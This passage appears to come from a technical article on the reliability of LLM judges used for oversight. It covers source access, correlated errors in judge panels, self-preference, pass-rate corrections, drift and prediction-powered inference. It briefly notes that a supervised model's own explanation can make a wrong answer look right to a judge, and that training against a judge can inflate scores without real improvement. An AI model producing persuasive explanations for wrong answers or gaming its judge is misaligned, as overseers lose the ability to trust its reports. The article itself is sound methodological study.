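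Kumar and colleagues measured the effect on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Three judges had accuracies of 56.5% to 58.7% when they saw only the claim and 77.5% to 79.5% when they also saw the document, counting supported and unsupported claims equally. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but was far less accurate without the document than the cheapest was with it.

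In another test, the judge found 90.8% of the errors when given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the text, compared with 92.7% when given the full text. It raised slightly more false alarms with the shorter text. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for each objection reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

Developers often have a correct answer and may give the judge that instead of the source. The judge's accuracy on two kinds of task shows that whether this helps depends on how many answers would be acceptable.

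| Material shown to the judge | News summaries | Questions with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Reference answer only | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Source only | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| Source and reference answer | 61.8% | 90.3% |

A good summary can include facts that the reference summary leaves out, but the judge tended to treat these as errors. When the judge had the article, adding the reference summary raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%. A reference proof might likewise lead a judge to reject a valid proof that uses a different approach, although Kumar and colleagues did not test proofs.

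Acting on feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant material can make work worse. In one experiment, models had to follow instructions that a program could check, and their first responses met 84% of the requirements. After they revised on the advice of a judge that could not see the instructions, they met only 70%. They met 87% when simply told to revise, and 90% when given the program's list of failures. Advice from a judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements lowered the share nearly as much as advice from the judge that saw neither.

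Only 32 of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues recorded in advance and tested met the thresholds they had set, so their theory of what judges need is much less well supported than the measured benefit of seeing the source. That benefit is consistent with the earlier experiments in which reading a model's explanation made judges more lenient, because the supervised model writes its own explanation and can make a wrong answer look right, but it does not write the source document. For a reasoning chain that reports passing tests, the equivalent of the source would be the test records.

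### Why panels gain less than expected

Suppose three judges vote, and each errs on 20% of items. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them err on the same item is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

so the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If the three always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time and the extra judges add nothing. Voting can even do harm. If exactly two judges err on 30% of the items, with each possible pair responsible for a third of these, each judge still errs 20% of the time but the majority errs 30% of the time.

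Repeated verdicts from the same model tend to be wrong on the same comparisons. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between these errors on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, it was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. This explains why, as mentioned earlier, a majority of five verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 judge was only about two percentage points more accurate than a single verdict.

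That judge is an odd test of voting because it was right less than half the time, so a majority of five independent judges with the same accuracy would do even worse. The full set of single-model juries is better evidence. Predictions that assumed independent errors missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while predictions that used the measured correlations missed by 0.8.

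Panels of different models also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the standard. A formula from survey statistics converts n judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

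n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, calculated as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). In the first collection, the panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. In a second collection, the panel was right on 77.7% and its best member on 84.2%. A developer may not know beforehand which judge is best, so a panel still gives some protection against choosing a poor one. But when all nine judges agreed on an item in the first collection, they were wrong 9% of the time. If their errors were independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never be wrong.

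Stronger judges make fewer errors but can share more of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one judge. A panel of 11 that mixed strong and weak models had more independent errors but was right only 91.5% of the time. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better than the three strong judges (71.3% against 68.0%).

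Panels sometimes outperform all their members. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports this for a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations, although by the same formula the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Feng and colleagues found that panels reduced inconsistency by 6% to 15% on easy pairs, but by only 2% to 4% on hard pairs, where help is most needed. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a way to avoid relying on a panel's agreement, which is to check its approvals against sources when the risk of shared error is high.

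### Circularity and self-preference

A judge can also share errors with the model it is judging. A model that confuses amplitude with frequency may write the faulty violin solution described earlier and then, as the judge, approve it for the same reason. The essay *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* calls this circularity and compares it to a child grading their own schoolwork. The scores may be high and stable, but they mean little because the judge approves the mistakes the model makes.

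The essay recommends that human experts list the specific points a good answer must contain, so that the LLM only has to check for them. For the violin question, the list might include the fact that the mute adds mass. This safeguard fails if an LLM also writes the list. It suits questions whose essential points an expert already knows, which may not include the hardest problems in oversight.

Judges may also favour their own answers or those of related models. A judge that often chooses its own answers is not necessarily biased, because those answers may be better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. A fairer test compares how the judge and outside judges rank the same answer. In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Showing or hiding which model wrote each answer changed the bias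 by only about 8%. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own outputs even when grading against a rubric, and more strongly when they recognised the outputs as their own.

Other studies found little or no such bias. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges slightly favoured their own model family and a third was slightly harsher on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no detectable family preference after adjusting for answer quality using human ratings.

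The results may be mixed partly because judges respond to different cues. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having ten models rate sets of story requirements chosen from a common list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told who had chosen each set. Judges scored a set higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship is therefore sensible, but it cannot stop a judge from approving a false premise when the judge makes the same mistake.

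### Correcting a pass rate

Even a biased judge can help to estimate how many answers are good, if people have measured its errors on a sample. Let θ be the true share of good answers, a the share of good answers the judge accepts, and b the share of bad answers it accepts. The overall pass rate p is then

p = aθ + b(1 − θ)

which rearranges to

θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers, 40% of bad ones, and 80% of all answers. The true share of good answers is then (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 73%.

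This correction dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to LLM judges and calculates its uncertainty, since a and b come from a limited sample. If people had checked 100 good and 100 bad answers in the example, the estimate of 73% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

If people checked 200 randomly chosen answers and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 6 points. The judge in the example therefore saves no work the first time. Lee and colleagues similarly found that, for seven judges on a collection of chatbot comparisons, using human labels alone would have been more precise. On an easier collection, a judge was accurate enough for the correction to help. Measuring a and b once and reusing them for later batches would save more work, but only if the two rates stay the same.

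### When the correction goes stale

Suppose a developer changes the wording of the model's answers, and the share of good ones stays at 73%. The judge now accepts 97% of the good answers and 55% of the bad ones, so its pass rate rises to about 85.6%. The old correction gives

(0.856 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.83

and the developer sees an improvement of ten percentage points although nothing has improved. With the new acceptance rates, the formula gives (0.856 − 0.55) / (0.97 − 0.55), or 73% again. Training against a judge is likely to cause this problem.

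Using the same correction for two models can rank them in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened the gap to 33 points. The correction formula divides by a − b, the difference between the judge's two acceptance rates, so a small difference magnifies any error in the rates. This difference was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

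Some corrections carry over to similar systems. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fitted a correction to one system and found that it also worked for a near-copy, a stronger model and a version with a different prompt. For a system designed to be unhelpful, the corrected scores overestimated quality by 0.31. They recommend checking the correction on a small fresh sample from each new system and not reporting an absolute score if it no longer fits. They used GPT-5's ratings as the standard instead of people's, so their test could not reveal mistakes that GPT-5 shared with the judge.

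The judge can also change without notice if a company updates the model behind its service. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of answers with human labels and having the current judge rescore them regularly. If the scores shift, the judge must have changed. In tests that replaced one Gemini model with another, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs. It would not detect the problem in the example above, because the model's new wording does not appear in the old answers, so a developer also needs fresh samples.

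### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's verdicts on many answers with human labels on a random sample of the same answers. The simplest version is

θ̂ = p + (h − s)

where θ̂ is the estimated share of good answers, p is the judge's pass rate on all the answers, s is its pass rate on the sample, and h is the share of the sample that people consider good. If the judge passes 80% of all answers and 82% of the sample, while people approve 75% of the sample, the estimate is 0.80 + (0.75 − 0.82), or 73%.

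Because people label answers from the system being measured, the method does not depend on old acceptance rates. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. If the verdicts carry no information, it uses only the human labels. Fiedler found it the most dependable of the methods he compared, although it still overestimated Gemma's lead on the biology questions.

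For the judge that accepts 95% of good and 40% of bad answers, PPI++ would make 200 human checks about as informative as 320 without a judge. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can reduce the number of human checks needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, as in much of scalable oversight.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that the choice of what to label does not depend on earlier results. A team that sends people only the suspicious answers would need a different method. All these corrections estimate an average and cannot identify which of the accepted answers are bad. They also require people who can label the sample correctly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that expert ratings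 remain the standard for safety assessment, but trustworthy labels may not exist for a research proof that experts cannot follow.

### What to report about a judge

Several of these studies propose information that developers should publish with a judge's results.

| What to report | What it helps to detect | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The items judged, the number of unreadable replies, and the treatment of ties | Scores that depend on which verdicts the software counted | Yang and colleagues |
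| The share of verdicts that change when the answers swap places or one gains padding | Bias towards a position or towards length | Yang and colleagues |
| The error correlation in a panel, as well as its size | Agreement that comes from shared errors | Yang and colleagues |
| Acceptance rates for good and bad answers, with margins of error | A judge that barely tells the two apart | Fiedler |
| The same rates for each system compared | A correction that suits one system and misrepresents another | Fiedler |
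| The correction used, and the size and origin of the human-checked sample | Raw pass rates presented as accuracy | Fiedler |
| Results on a small fresh sample from each new system | A correction that has gone stale | Landesberg and Narayan |

These proposals mainly concern verdicts. A developer who relies on a judge to assess reasoning should also report how often the judge's stated reasons identify the real error. The figures in the table don't show whether a judge rejects flawed proofs for the wrong reasons, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did.

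If a − b is small or clearly differs between the systems compared, Fiedler advises developers to weaken their claims rather than choose the correction that gives the most favourable result.
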